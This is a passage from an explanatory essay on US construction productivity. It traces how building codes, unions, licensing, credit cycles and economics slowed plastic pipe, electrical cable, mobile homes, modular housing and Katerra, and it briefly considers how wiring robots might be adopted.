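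Cost was the main problem. The construction company Kajima calculated that its version would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which would take at least 20 years because each factory could work on only one building at a time. The slow pace also made the systems hard to improve, because engineers had to wait months or years to learn how each change had worked. Publications about the systems stopped in the early 2000s, and in 2021 Potter could find no sign that anyone was still using them.

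The Japanese companies had the size and research budgets that D'Amico and colleagues say American home builders lack, but they still could not make the machines profitable. This counts against the land-use explanation, though not decisively, because a model of suburban housing developments may not apply to tall office buildings. Potter's explanation fits the Japanese case better, since he describes the same obstacles in ordinary building: high set-up costs, few repetitions, and delays that moved elsewhere.

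Japan's case is limited evidence about today's robots, though, because its machines could not adapt to an ordinary building. Much of the expense came from adapting everything else to them.

### Machinery, slumps and skills

American builders use little machinery, and their use of it has changed little in half a century. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lesprom, machines accounted for 4 per cent of construction costs in 1948 and 12 per cent in 1968, then slipped to about 10 per cent in the 1970s and stayed there. The earlier rise coincided with the productivity boom. NAHB's *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026), an article from the home builders' trade association, adds that most of the industry's common tools and machines already existed by the 1950s.

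Goldman's economists estimate that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity since 1965, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 points in other industries. Construction productivity growth has trailed the wider economy's by about 2.2 points a year over the same period, so on these figures the technology shortfall of 0.2 to 0.5 points explains at most a quarter of the gap.

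It is also unclear whether a lack of machinery is a cause or a symptom. Builders may have bought few machines because their firms were small, as the land-use model implies, or because the machines on sale didn't suit varied sites, as Potter's account implies. D'Amico and colleagues find that larger firms have more capital per employee across construction as a whole, but slightly less among firms that build only housing. This counts against the first explanation for housing.

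Swings in demand could discourage investment too. A firm that owns an expensive machine has to keep paying for it during a slump, whereas it can lay off a crew or stop hiring a subcontractor. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Slumps do distort productivity figures. Zarenski (2026), in *Construction Briefs Jan 2026 Data Update*, reports that the volume of American construction fell by 4 per cent between January and October 2025 while the number of jobs rose by 0.5 per cent. Output per job therefore fell by more than 4 per cent, presumably because firms kept workers on with less to do. Such slumps can explain a bad year, but they can't explain a fifty-year trend unless they have become steadily worse.

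The common explanation that the workforce is ageing or less skilled has even less evidence behind it. AGC's *Data DIGest* (2026), a contractors' association newsletter, mentions that many experienced workers are retiring. These retirements may well hurt productivity now, but they can't have caused a slowdown that began around 1970.

### What each explanation predicts for robots

The explanations for the stagnation lead to different predictions about how much a robot would help if it could enter an ordinary house, find the studs and pipes wherever they were, and run cable without any change to the design.

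According to the land-use explanation, small builders don't develop new technology because they can't spread the cost over enough houses. That would matter less for a general-purpose robot, because its maker could spread the research cost over sales to warehouses and factories too, and small builders would only have to buy or rent it. This may not work, because manufacturers that supply builders could have spread the cost of earlier inventions the same way, yet their patenting fell behind other manufacturers' after 1980. Small projects would still be a handicap if the robot took long to move between sites. The robot should therefore spread fastest in large developments and in cities with lenient land-use rules. Cities with strict rules would get cheaper wiring but few extra homes, because the rules would still limit the number built.

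Potter's explanation implies the sharpest break with the past, because earlier machines needed repetition or a building designed around them, and this robot would need neither. But if it needed half a day of set-up for a two-day job, it would have much the same trouble as the Japanese robots of the 1980s. Delays would still move to other steps. A robot might wire a house overnight, but the drywall crew would have to wait for the inspector. The saving to buyers would also be limited. By Potter's figures, construction makes up about 60 per cent of the price of a new house and labour about half of construction costs, so halving the labour cost of every trade would cut the price by about 15 per cent. Robots that did only the electrical work would save far less.

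If thin investment and swings in demand caused the stagnation, contractors will be slow to buy robots even when the robots work well. They would probably rent them by the day or pay by the job, and cut back in a slump. The owner of a general-purpose robot could send it to do other work when building slowed, which was impossible with a factory on top of a skyscraper. A rise in machinery's share of costs above the 10 per cent or so where it has been since the 1970s would be an early sign that this explanation no longer held.

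A shortage of skilled workers would speed up adoption, because contractors would use robots to take on jobs they now turn away. How much the robots helped would depend on their skills. A robot that still needed a journeyman to plan and check its work would let each journeyman do more, but that would only partly relieve the shortage if journeymen were retiring faster than firms could train replacements.

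## How have codes, licences and trade rules slowed new building methods?

Local codes took decades to allow some cheaper building products. Plastic pipe went on sale in the United States in the late 1940s, but in 1969 three-quarters of local codes still did not allow it for house drains. The National Electrical Code added cable with a non-metal covering in 1926, but almost a third of the places in a 1970 survey still did not permit it. The delays seem to have shortened once towns stopped writing their own codes. By the 1980s, builders were not using many methods that the codes already allowed.

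### From testing laboratory to building site

Before electricians everywhere can use a new kind of connector or cable, a laboratory has to certify it, a model code has to allow it, and states and cities have to adopt that edition of the code. Local inspectors then have to accept it, and contractors and their workers have to want to use it.

Certification, or product listing, goes back to the Chicago world's fair of 1893. According to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*, the jute covering on a display of more than 100,000 light bulbs there often caught fire. William Henry Merrill, a Boston electrical inspector, came to deal with the problem and soon founded Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products. Before a laboratory can test a new kind of product, somebody has to write a standard to test it against. PHCPPros' *A History of CPVC in Residential Plumbing* dates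 the first test house for CPVC, a plastic that can carry hot water, to 1959 and the first national standard to 1968, nine years later.

A new edition of the National Electrical Code comes out every three years. For the 2026 edition, its committees dealt with 3,933 proposals and 1,800 comments from the public, according to EC&M's *Top 25 Changes in the 2026 National Electrical Code* (2025). A proposal that misses one edition usually waits for the next. During work on the 2026 edition, a committee held over a proposal to delete the redundant words "to be installed" throughout, according to a file from the NFPA, the association that writes the code.

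Competitors can also block a product at this stage. In 1980 the code's committees were ready to allow a plastic version of conduit, the tubing that protects wires. The largest American maker of steel conduit and its allies signed up about 230 new members of the association to vote against it, and the proposal lost by a few votes. According to Duke's 1988 staff report for the Federal Trade Commission, *Local Building Codes and the Use of Cost-Saving Methods*, the 1981 edition left plastic conduit out, the 1984 edition allowed it in buildings of up to three floors, and the 1987 edition allowed it in all buildings. The steel company later lost a Supreme Court antitrust case over the vote.

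States adopt each edition of the National Electrical Code at their own pace. The 2026 edition came out in August 2025. In October, officials at the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2025) were reviewing its changes and noting any concerns and costs. Texas was fairly quick, applying it from September 1, 2026 (Houston Permitting Center, *2026 National Electrical Code Effective September 1, 2026*). Counts from the equipment maker Eaton and the distributor Newark (*2026 National Electrical Code*) show how far behind other states can be.

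| Edition of the code | States using it, February 2021 | States using it, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not yet published | 20 |
| 2020 | 9 | 19 |
| 2017 | 27 | 5 |
| 2014 | 8 | none listed |
| 2008 | 2 | 2 |

The 2020 edition was available from August 2019, but only nine states were using it a year and a half later. After six years, 39 states were using either that edition or the next one.

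Going by these dates, a product that just misses the deadline for one edition becomes legal under the ordinary rules in most states roughly six to eleven years later, if nobody objects. The manufacturer waits three years for the next deadline, then about two more for the new edition to come out. Texas took a year to adopt the latest edition, and most states take up to six. An inspector can sometimes approve the product earlier as a special case.

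Inspectors have a lot of discretion over unconventional building methods. Duke explains that a builder who wants to use one must show that it meets the code's standards, and may have to pay for tests. Some inspectors accept an engineer's stamp, while others ask for so much proof that the builder gives up. The model codes usually allow any method that performs well enough, but their electrical and plumbing rules mostly list the permitted materials and methods. The licensed trades therefore have less room to experiment than carpenters do.

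Codes slow new tools less because they mostly regulate the finished work. Electricians could start using cordless drills without any change to the electrical code. But a tool that changes what stays in the building may need new rules. Nail guns often use thinner nails than the ones carpenters drive by hand, so builders needed new tables showing how many to use.

A robot that ran ordinary listed cable through ordinary studs would need no new entry in the code. But a robot might be much easier to build if it used snap-together connectors or pre-wired wall panels, and any new connector or panel would have to go through the whole approval process.

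### Plastic drain pipe, 1948 to 1973

The American plastic pipe industry began in 1948, according to a federal report on plastic plumbing, *Review of Performance Characteristics, Standards and Regulatory Restrictions* (Wyly, Parker and colleagues, 1975). Plastic pipe is light, doesn't rust, and needs no torch to join. Sales for all uses grew from $0.5 million in 1948 to $50 million in 1957 and $548 million in 1972.

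Early plastic pipe was not ready for houses. PVC, now common in drains, overcame its technical and cost problems only in the late 1950s, according to *Institutional Analysis of Research and Socialization in Housing* (Furlong and Nutt-Powell, 1979). ABS, another plastic, was first used in oil fields and chemical plants. The manufacturers' guide *ABS Plastic Pipe & Fittings* reports that the Arizona builder John F. Long put it in an experimental house in 1959. A federal product standard for ABS drain pipe took effect in April 1965.

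Duke reports that plastic drain pipe had been available for 18 years before any model code association approved it, six years after the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, did. If the 18 years run from 1948, the first approval came in about 1966. The Southern model code still left out PVC that year without explanation. In 1968, makers of cast-iron pipe sued another model code association to stop it from publishing a code that allowed PVC.

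Local codes then changed quickly. Surveys reported by Wyly and colleagues found that the share of codes allowing plastic drains in single-family houses rose from 25 per cent in 1969 to 50 per cent in 1970, 71 per cent in 1971 and 86 per cent in 1973. Approval for apartments took longer. In a later survey, 70 per cent of local codes allowed plastic drains in low-rise apartments, but only 49 per cent in high-rises.

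Furlong and Nutt-Powell blame the delay in adopting plastic pipe mainly on the makers of metal pipe and the plumbers' unions. Both influenced how codes were written, and they could resist in many places because power was scattered among local authorities. In San Francisco, the unions used the local code to keep plastic pipe out until the federal housing department (HUD), which was paying for a project there, pressed the city to allow it. Boston limited plastic pipe to a height of fifty feet, so the plumbing in a sixty-foot house had to start with a few feet of metal.

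In Germany, sales of PVC pipe tripled in the year after a national standard came in. In 1971, forecasters expected the same growth to take ten years in the United States. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because German sales started from a low level and a small market is easier to triple. Better evidence that local building codes slowed adoption is that food plants, paper mills and pipeline companies in the United States, which were outside those codes, took up plastic pipe with little resistance.

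The opponents had technical reasons as well as business ones. Wyly and colleagues note that plastic drain pipe softens near the temperature of boiling water, expands more than metal as it warms, and can spread fire and toxic smoke between rooms if builders install it badly. Early users had complained of noise, leaks and sagging pipes. In 1975, researchers still didn't know how well plastic would resist household chemicals over many years, and they were still studying fire in apartment buildings, the subject of HUD's *Fire Endurance of Gypsum Board Walls And Chases* (1975).

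Some plastic pipe later failed and caused expensive damage. A trade article that the fire consultant Zicherman (1990) sent to a plastics company reported $250 million in damages in California from faulty ABS drain pipe made with recycled or otherwise impure plastic. Codes had allowed polybutylene, a plastic used for water pipes in millions of American homes from the late 1970s, but it often leaked, and its makers agreed to a settlement of nearly $1 billion in 1995.

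General acceptance in houses took about 25 years. Engineers needed roughly the first ten to make the product good enough. Answering reasonable safety questions took some of the other fifteen, but the lawsuits, the unexplained exclusion and the rapid change after 1969 suggest that much of that delay was avoidable.

### Why some towns waited longer than others

Oster and Quigley (1977), in *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, tried to explain why some places allowed new methods long before others. An earlier version of their paper, in the National Bureau of Standards' *Research and Innovation in the Building Regulatory Process*, describes their analysis of 608 cities and towns, which used a 1970 survey of local building departments. They looked at four methods that experts considered safe: plastic-sheathed cable in place of wires in metal conduit, drain pipes assembled in a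 factory, and, for inside walls that carry no weight, thinner studs and studs placed 24 inches apart instead of 16.

To measure how fast each method spread, Oster and Quigley fitted an S-shaped curve. If p is the share of places that allow a method in year t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt.

The left side increases by about 4.39 as p goes from 10 to 90 per cent, so that rise in p takes 4.39/b years. For cable, b is 0.1047, so the rise takes 42 years. The curve reaches 50 per cent in about 1961.

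| Method | Places allowing it in 1970 | Years to spread from 10% to 90% of places | Extra delay in a fully unionised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic-sheathed cable | 69% | 42 | 20 years |
| Factory-assembled drain pipes | 55% | 50 | 7 years |
| Thinner studs | 71% | 47 | 4 years |
| Studs 24 inches apart | 53% | 53 | 9 years |

The last column gives the estimated extra delay in an area where every building worker belonged to a union, compared with one where none did. The estimate for thinner studs, the method that would least affect carpenters' work, is too uncertain to tell from zero. Cable, which directly threatened electricians' work, has the longest delay. This pattern supports the idea that unions resisted methods that took work from their members, but factory-assembled pipes don't fit it well. They took a lot of work away from plumbers, yet their extra delay was only seven years.

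One more year of schooling for the chief building official was associated with allowing a method one to two years earlier. Evidence on the size of building firms is less consistent. In the conference version, larger firms were associated with more permissive codes for only one of the four methods, but the abstract of the published article includes firm size among the factors that mattered.

The study has some weaknesses. For 147 of the 608 places, Oster and Quigley had to estimate unionisation from statewide figures. They also used 1970 figures, including the official's level of education, to explain decisions made over several decades. Unions were often strong in older, denser cities, which had other reasons to be strict, such as the risk of fire spreading between buildings. So unions probably don't explain all of the 20-year delay for cable.

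Cable also shows that including a product in a model code does not ensure its quick acceptance. According to Dini's *History of Residential Wiring*, General Cable invented the first non-metallic cable, under the brand name Romex, a few years before the National Electrical Code included it in 1926. Much of the country took decades to accept the cable.

It is uncertain how much these restrictions added to the cost of a house. In the late 1960s, a federal commission estimated that allowing non-metallic cable would save $50 to $300 on a $12,000 house. It also calculated that the combined cost of 21 excessive requirements amounted to 15 per cent of construction costs, but no single town was likely to impose all of them. Other studies reviewed in the National Bureau of Standards paper put the cost of local codes at between less than 1 per cent and about 8 per cent of the price of a house, with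 most estimates at the low end.

### What builders did when codes allowed more

Locally written codes had nearly disappeared by the early 1980s. Duke obtained the codes in force in 162 cities in 1981 and found that 97 per cent used a model code or a state code based on one, compared with about 47 per cent of cities in a 1964 survey. The federal government had made model codes a condition of urban renewal grants, and courts had begun to overturn local rules that had no good safety reason. Adopting a model code also cost only a few hundred dollars, while New York City spent $1.5 million rewriting its own code between 1965 and 1968.

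Many cities had already switched by 1970, when a third of the places in Oster and Quigley's study still banned cable. The places with bans may have kept old editions or added their own restrictions. Duke checked for such restrictions in 1981 and found no amendments banning any of the methods in his study.

He then used a 1981 survey by the research arm of the National Association of Home Builders to see which methods builders used. Among 901 builders, about two-thirds used one of the cheaper ways of framing a roof, but only about 5 per cent used factory-assembled drain pipes, known as plumbing trees, and 0.4 per cent used factory-wired electrical panels. The plumbing trees and the panels each saved about $50 or less per house.

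Builders were more likely to use a method if it saved a lot of money and if buyers didn't think it made the house worse. Most of the methods were more common among larger builders. For example, 18 per cent of those who built at least 100 houses a year used plumbing trees, compared with 1.6 per cent of those who built fewer than ten. Duke found no significant effect of unionisation.

The study can't show that codes no longer mattered. Duke did not ask whether the model codes were too strict, and he couldn't observe what inspectors said when a builder proposed something new. The survey left out plastic pipe and cable, and none of the methods it included would have changed building much. The sample had no builders from the four largest cities, where unions were often strong. But his results suggest that lifting a ban is not enough to get builders to adopt a method that saves little or needs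 many identical houses to pay off.

Blackley and Shepard (1996), in *The Diffusion of Innovation in Home Building*, reached a similar result with a later survey. They counted how many of ten new methods and materials each of 417 builders used in 1987. Firm size, building type and region mattered most. They found no support for the claims that a fragmented industry and builders with unionised employees adopt fewer new methods.

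The model predicted the exact number of methods for only about a third of the builders, so much of the variation remains unexplained. The union result is also weaker than it looks for the licensed trades, because it concerns the builder's own employees and most home builders hire electricians and plumbers through subcontractors. If codes and unions differed mainly between regions, the regional effects in the model would have absorbed some of their influence.

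These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Oster and Quigley analyse why some places allowed new methods up to 1970 and others did not, while the other two studies analyse why some builders used them in the 1980s, after most local bans had gone. Codes and unions could have caused long delays before 1970 yet had little effect on what an ordinary builder chose in 1987.

Plumbers and electricians could also be slow to change even when no rule prevented it. *Update on Plastic Plumbing*, in the builders' magazine JLC, found plumbers reluctant to use plastic for water supply, although there seemed to be no general code barrier. The switch was fast once it began in Britain, where the share of new homes with plastic water pipes rose from 7 per cent in 2001 to 90 per cent in 2007, according to the trade article *The 60-year ‘revolution’ goes on*.

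### The carpenters who would not hang the doors

Union contracts can block a new method even when the code allows it. The best-known example is *National Woodwork Mfrs. Assn. v. NLRB* (1967), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a housing project in Philadelphia. The general contractor, Frouge, had agreed that its carpenters would not have to handle doors that a factory had already cut to take hinges and locks. Frouge ordered such doors anyway, though it could have bought blank ones for the carpenters to cut on site. The carpenters refused to hang the factory-cut doors, and Frouge replaced them with blank ones.

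The door manufacturers' association complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, that the carpenters were illegally boycotting its members. American law forbids most boycotts in which a union puts pressure on one company to hurt another. The Supreme Court sided with the union by five votes to four. The majority held that the carpenters were protecting work they had traditionally done for their own employer, which is legal, and were not trying to change how the door factories treated their workers.

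The Court limited this protection ten years later in a case about pipefitters. They had refused to install heating and cooling units because a factory had already fitted the internal pipes, work that their contract reserved for them. The general contractor had specified those units, and the subcontractor who employed the pipefitters had no power to change them. The Court ruled that the refusal was an illegal boycott. A union can lawfully defend traditional work when its own employer controls who does it, but it has much less protection when the customer or the general contractor has already made that decision.

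The same reasoning could apply to robots. An agreement between an electrical contractor and its union not to use robots to pull cable would probably be lawful, since the contractor decides how its own crews work. But it might be unlawful for the electricians to refuse a job because the general contractor had specified pre-wired walls.

Such agreements matter less than they did in 1967 because fewer building workers belong to unions. Union membership averaged 48 per cent across the places in Oster and Quigley's study in about 1970. It is now around a tenth for construction as a whole, though higher among electricians. Work rules also failed to keep out factory-fitted doors permanently, and these are now common in American houses.

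### What trade licences do

Even after a code allows a simpler building method, licensing can limit the savings to materials and hours by keeping out cheaper workers. Plastic pipe, for example, is much easier to join than iron. *Regulation*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason about Californian plumbers' opposition to a flexible pipe, quotes a master plumber's old warning that if plastic came in, "Anybody with a hacksaw and a can of glue can be a plumber." Plastic did come in, but in most places people still need a licence, or a licensed supervisor, to plumb other people's houses for pay.

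Economists generally find that licensing raises pay and reduces the number of workers. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15 per cent and cuts employment by more than a quarter. These averages over many occupations are less informative about electricians, because most states license them and there are few unlicensed states to compare.

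Evidence on safety is thinner. Kleiner and Park (2014), in *Life, Limbs, and Licensing*, found little sign that stricter state rules reduced injuries or deaths among electricians between 1992 and 2007. That does not show whether the rules protect residents from bad wiring. Carroll and Gaston (1981), in *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received*, found more accidental electrocutions in states with fewer electricians per person. Some homeowners may do their own wiring when electricians are scarce or expensive, but those states may also differ in other ways, such as having more farms, where people work around pumps and overhead lines.

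Neither study measures the fires and hidden faults that electrical licences are mainly meant to prevent. Inspections also catch some bad work, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of licensing. The claim that licensing improves safety is plausible but mostly untested, and there is stronger evidence that it raises costs.

Higher pay can also encourage new methods. In Duke's data, builders were significantly more likely to use plumbing trees where plumbers earned more. If licensing raises the hourly cost of an electrician, a contractor would save more by using a machine instead, if the law allows it.

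## Why did factory-built housing not take over?

Factory-built housing came close to taking over the cheaper end of the American market. In 1973, factories shipped about 580,000 mobile homes, roughly one for every two single-family houses that builders started on site. In 2024, they shipped about 100,000. Shipments collapsed after lenders made many bad loans, and they had already collapsed by 1976, when the federal building code that some economists blame took effect. Factories have kept most of their cost advantage since the code took effect.

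Factory-built housing has gone further than any other American attempt to replace hand crews with machines, so it is the best historical test of whether regulation or economics holds mechanisation back. Of the two main kinds, manufactured homes (which the industry called mobile homes until 1980) follow a single federal code, while modular homes have to meet the same state and local codes as site-built ones.

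### The rise of the mobile home

Many towns used trailer bans dating from the 1930s, or new zoning rules, to push mobile homes out to industrial areas and rural land. Horwich (2025) explains in *Learning from the first (and only) manufactured housing boom*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the bans unexpectedly helped manufacturers. Because towns had insisted that mobile homes weren't homes, they could hardly apply their housing codes to them.

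The industry's trade association then agreed on standards for plumbing, wiring and heating, and spent the 1960s persuading states to make them compulsory. By 1973, 44 states had mobile-home codes, mostly based on the same standard. A factory could therefore buy special machinery to make one simple product and sell that product over a wide area, while makers of plastic pipe were still trying to get their pipe accepted one town at a time. Suppliers also had a large market for new parts.

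Measured in 1960 dollars, the price of a mobile home fell from about $18 a square foot in 1960 to $6 in 1973. The price of a comparable site-built house rose slightly, to almost twice the mobile home's price. A typical 700-square-foot mobile home cost about $6,500 in 1973, and most buyers had no subsidy. In *Mass Production of Houses in Factories in the United States*, Falcettoni, Schmitz and Wright (2024) describe the mobile home industry as a great success and the country's only experiment in mass-producing houses.

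Mobile homes were cheap partly because they were built to a lower standard. Their rate of fire deaths was about three times that of conventional homes. Even so, site builders did not come close to cutting prices by two-thirds over the same years.

### Operation Breakthrough

While mobile homes boomed, the federal government tried to bring factory methods to the rest of the housing market. In 1968, Congress set a goal of 26 million new or renovated homes in ten years and told HUD, the recently created housing department, to test new building technology. George Romney, who had run the car maker American Motors, became head of HUD in 1969 and launched Operation Breakthrough that May.

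Watkins describes three phases in *HUD and PD&R's Early Contributions to Innovation in Building Technologies*. In the first, 22 producers, including General Electric and a company set up by Levitt & Sons, designed housing systems that ranged from precast concrete to units made largely of plastic. In the second, producers built more than 2,900 homes at nine sites. In the third, they were to build 25,000 homes, mostly for HUD-subsidised buyers or tenants.

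HUD also tried to keep local codes from obstructing factory-built housing. The National Bureau of Standards wrote performance criteria for homes to use in place of the usual lists of permitted materials. States that hosted a site had to let HUD override local building and zoning codes, although the extent varied in practice, according to Rupnik, Smith and Schmetterer's HUD-commissioned study, *HUD's Past, Present, and Future Role in Accelerating U.S. Offsite Construction*.

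Factory builders therefore had friendlier rules than usual and the promise of a large market, but by March 1976 they had finished only 18,000 of the 25,000 homes. In GAO's *Operation Breakthrough* (1976), Congress's auditors blamed the shortfall on an unexpected drop in housing demand, HUD's suspension of subsidies that producers were counting on, and some systems that had little potential to save money. Rupnik and colleagues report that most of the companies went bankrupt by the end of the decade.

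Factories suffered more from the slump than ordinary builders did because they had high fixed costs. Regulation and politics also mattered. Watkins notes that building unions, zoning boards and code officials regained their power as the programme lost its champions. The programme is poor evidence of how much factory methods could save, because HUD never gave Congress the cost comparisons it had asked for.

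Operation Breakthrough did make it easier to get factory-built homes approved. In 1969, California set up a state approval programme so that manufacturers did not need each town to inspect the work inside the walls. By 1974, 35 states had similar programmes.

### The 1974 law and the collapse

In 1974, Congress told HUD to replace the states' mobile-home codes with a federal one. The new code took effect in 1976, and states and towns may not set different construction standards for anything it covers. The law defined a manufactured home as one built on a permanent chassis, the steel frame that supports it on the road. Before then, buyers often removed the frame and wheels and put the home on an ordinary foundation, sometimes over a basement.

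Manufacturers had wanted the industry's own standard to become the uniform code, and more than 800 of the about 1,000 responses that HUD received asked it to adopt that standard. HUD declined to hand its authority to an outside body and wrote a stricter version, based partly on the faults it had found in 4,000 mobile homes bought for victims of Hurricane Agnes.

| Year | Homes shipped | Conditions |
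|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 60,000 | Few rules written for mobile homes |
| 1973 | 579,900 | State codes and easy credit |
| 1975 | 213,000 | Recession, with the HUD code not yet in force |
| 1998 | 373,000 | HUD code and easy credit |
| 2022 | 112,000 | HUD code and tighter credit |

Mobile-home shipments fell by 63 per cent between 1973 and 1975, and 40 per cent of manufacturers went out of business. The HUD code was not yet in force, so it can't have caused this, though the prospect of it may have put off some investment. The industry's failure to recover is harder to explain. By 1979, conventional building was back to 85 per cent of its previous peak, while mobile-home shipments had reached only 45 per cent of theirs.

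### Did the code sabotage the industry?

James Schmitz, the Minneapolis Fed economist who wrote the 2024 paper with Falcettoni and Wright, argues that the government deliberately held the industry back under pressure from conventional builders. "The whole HUD code was set up for the industry to fail," he told Horwich. Conventional builders felt threatened. In 1971, the magazine House & Home ran the headline "It's time to take the low-price market back from the mobiles."

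Schmitz thinks the code's fire and energy rules went further than safety required. They also applied in rural areas, where competing site builders often faced no building code. The chassis added to the cost and made basements deeper and more expensive. It also kept the home looking like a trailer, which made the home easier for towns to exclude and led lenders to treat it more like a car.

Brian Potter rejects most of this in *On Yglesias on Manufactured Homes*, pointing out that nearly every state already had rules for mobile homes, mostly based on the standard that HUD started from. Schmitz's account of the boom depends on those state codes, so the dispute is about how much the federal code added. HUD estimated the extra cost at about $380 a home, while dealers put it nearer $500, or about 4 per cent. In return, the gap in fire deaths between mobile and conventional homes disappeared.

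Zoning also became more lenient after the code, which is the opposite of what Schmitz's argument implies. The share of communities that allowed mobile homes on individual lots outside parks rose from 38 per cent in 1970 to 60 per cent in 1985. The share that allowed them in residential districts without a special review rose from under 1 per cent to 52 per cent.

The chassis was a bigger burden than the rest of the code. A 1980 study estimated that it cost about 12 per cent of the price of a home. But factories had been making homes with removable frames for years when HUD told its reviewers to reject them in 1986, and by then the industry had already failed to recover from its decline in the 1970s.

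The strongest evidence against Schmitz is that manufactured homes have stayed cheap. In 1973, site-built houses cost almost twice as much per square foot as manufactured homes. In 2022 they still did, at $168 against $88, according to Potter. The comparison isn't exact because the two kinds of home have different features, but Potter reports substantial savings even between similar homes.

Schmitz could fairly reply that prices might have kept falling as steeply as before 1973. The code also required every design to be approved and every home to be inspected in the factory, which burdened small manufacturers most and may have reduced competition. But the collapse in orders could also have stopped prices from falling, because factories had fewer homes over which to spread their fixed costs.

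### Loans, land and buyers

Bad lending explains the timing of the collapse better than the code does. In the early 1970s, lenders relaxed their standards to compete for mobile-home loans, which paid high interest. One lender later told Congress that it had invested heavily largely because of "our own greed". Then the recession put many blue-collar borrowers out of work. In the first half of 1975, lenders repossessed 10,000 to 20,000 homes a month. At the middle of that range, repossessed homes were coming onto the market almost as fast as factories were shipping new ones. Lenders also became far more cautious about new buyers.

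Manufactured housing went through another credit boom and bust in the 1990s. The number of lenders specialising in manufactured homes rose from 11 in 1993 to 24 in 1998, subprime lenders joined them, and 30-year loans became common. Shipments reached 373,000 in 1998 with the HUD code and the chassis rule both in force, so those rules did not prevent large sales when credit was easy. Repossessions then ran at 80,000 to 100,000 a year for several years, and the number of factories fell from 330 to 210.

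The two credit busts don't explain why shipments have stayed near 100,000 a year recently, when cheap homes are in short supply. One possible reason is that many buyers don't own the land under their home, so they take out a chattel loan, which is secured on movable property and usually has a higher interest rate than a mortgage. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Policies Could Unlock the Potential of Manufactured Housing* (2026), a mortgage can save a buyer up to $50,000 over the life of a $100,000 loan.

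However, Potter found that states where mortgages are common do not build more manufactured homes, and neither do states whose rules were rated lenient in an index HUD published in 2011. In 2004 Washington State told towns to regulate manufactured homes much like site-built ones, but this had no noticeable effect on shipments. California has some of the most permissive zoning for manufactured homes, yet they made up less than 4 per cent of its housing starts in 2022, about half the national share.

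These comparisons are crude because states differ in land prices, incomes and taste as well as law, but they suggest that no single rule is responsible. Many buyers still associate manufactured homes with trailer parks, and the manager of a Minnesota park told Horwich that it was hard even to get people through the door.

### Modular housing

Modular homes never needed a permanent chassis and can qualify for ordinary mortgages, but they account for only about 3 per cent of new single-family homes. In *How housing regulation holds back innovation*, Burnett (2026) blames rules designed for site-built homes. Inspectors may check the same home in the factory and again on site, and requirements differ from town to town.

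Starling and Tracy (2025), in *Delivering housing innovation on a flatbed trailer*, found such problems when they interviewed builders, developers and inspectors in Minnesota. One builder said that local inspectors had demanded changes to a building that state inspectors had already approved in the factory. The Minneapolis housing authority needed 11 variations of its design for 16 sites.

The interviews also suggest that the savings would be modest even without these problems. If everything went well, a modular project could be 20 to 50 per cent faster, which could cut its total cost by an average of 5 to 10 per cent. But modules need extra structure for transport, including two complete walls wherever two of them meet, so a modular project uses about 30 per cent more lumber than a site-built one. Developers may also have to pay for factory space before their financing is in place, and few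 insurers will cover the work.

The state approval programmes of the 1970s are a partial test of Burnett's view. In 1976, after most states had set up such programmes, factories other than mobile-home makers were shipping more than 250,000 homes a year. By 1992, they were shipping only about 60,000 single-family homes a year. Easier approval did not prevent the decline, although towns still controlled zoning and on-site work.

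Factory-made parts did much better than factory-made houses. HUD reports strong growth in sales of roof trusses and wall panels, which are easier to transport than whole rooms and fit into a house that crews otherwise build in the usual way. According to Pro Builder's *Study*, a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that site builders had come to rely more on such parts and had saved some money with them.

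### Katerra

Katerra had enough money to try to replace the whole system at once. Michael Marks, a former head of the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, co-founded it in 2015 to act as architect, engineer, general contractor and subcontractor on the same building. Its Phoenix factory made walls with the windows, insulation, wiring and plumbing already installed, which moved some of the licensed trades' work into the factory.

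The Japanese investor SoftBank led an $865 million funding round for Katerra in January 2018, according to Construction Dive. Katerra used the money to buy architecture firms and a general contractor, and by early 2019 it was valued at more than $4 billion. Later that year, it laid off more than 100 people, pulled out of about half a dozen projects and closed its Phoenix factory. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021 after raising close to $3 billion without making a profit, according to ENR's *Katerra Files for Bankruptcy, Seeks to Reorganize US Operations*.

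According to court filings described in The Real Deal's *Inside Katerra's final days* (2021), Katerra lost $2.78 billion between 2018 and 2020. It had guaranteed customers a maximum price and given discounts to some of its older customers, and its costs then ran far over budget. In March 2021 its lender, Greensill Capital, became insolvent. A planned $147 million investment from Saudi Arabia also fell through, and Katerra struggled to get the bonds that guarantee customers a contractor will finish the job. The company also blamed the pandemic.

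None of these causes was a building code, a licence or a permit. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Katerra, but the investigation concerned inflated financial figures at its renovation business. Differences between local codes may have added to the cost overruns, though the company did not list them among its main problems.

Outside observers put more weight on customers. Developers preferred the subcontractors they already knew. Ken Lowney, an architect with experience of factory-built apartments, told Construction Dive that factories often try to make customers use a few standard apartment plans, and "no one ever sticks to it". Katerra is some evidence that money alone can't make factory building profitable, but it is a weak test of factory building in general, because it bought more than 20 companies in six years and had little chance to improve any one product.

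### Sweden and Japan

Factory methods are common in Sweden and Japan, where governments spent decades supporting them. Results in those countries help distinguish how much factories build from how much they save.

Factories build about 85 per cent of Sweden's single-family homes and 30 to 40 per cent of its apartment buildings, according to *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, another of Potter's essays. Sweden has had one national building code since 1950. The government paid for research on factory-made timber houses in the 1930s, and between 1965 and 1974 it supported the construction of a million homes, favouring projects with repeated designs. Helena Lidelöw, a Swedish housing executive, says in Offsite Builder's *The Nordic Track* that this programme is a large part of why Swedes find factory-built homes normal.

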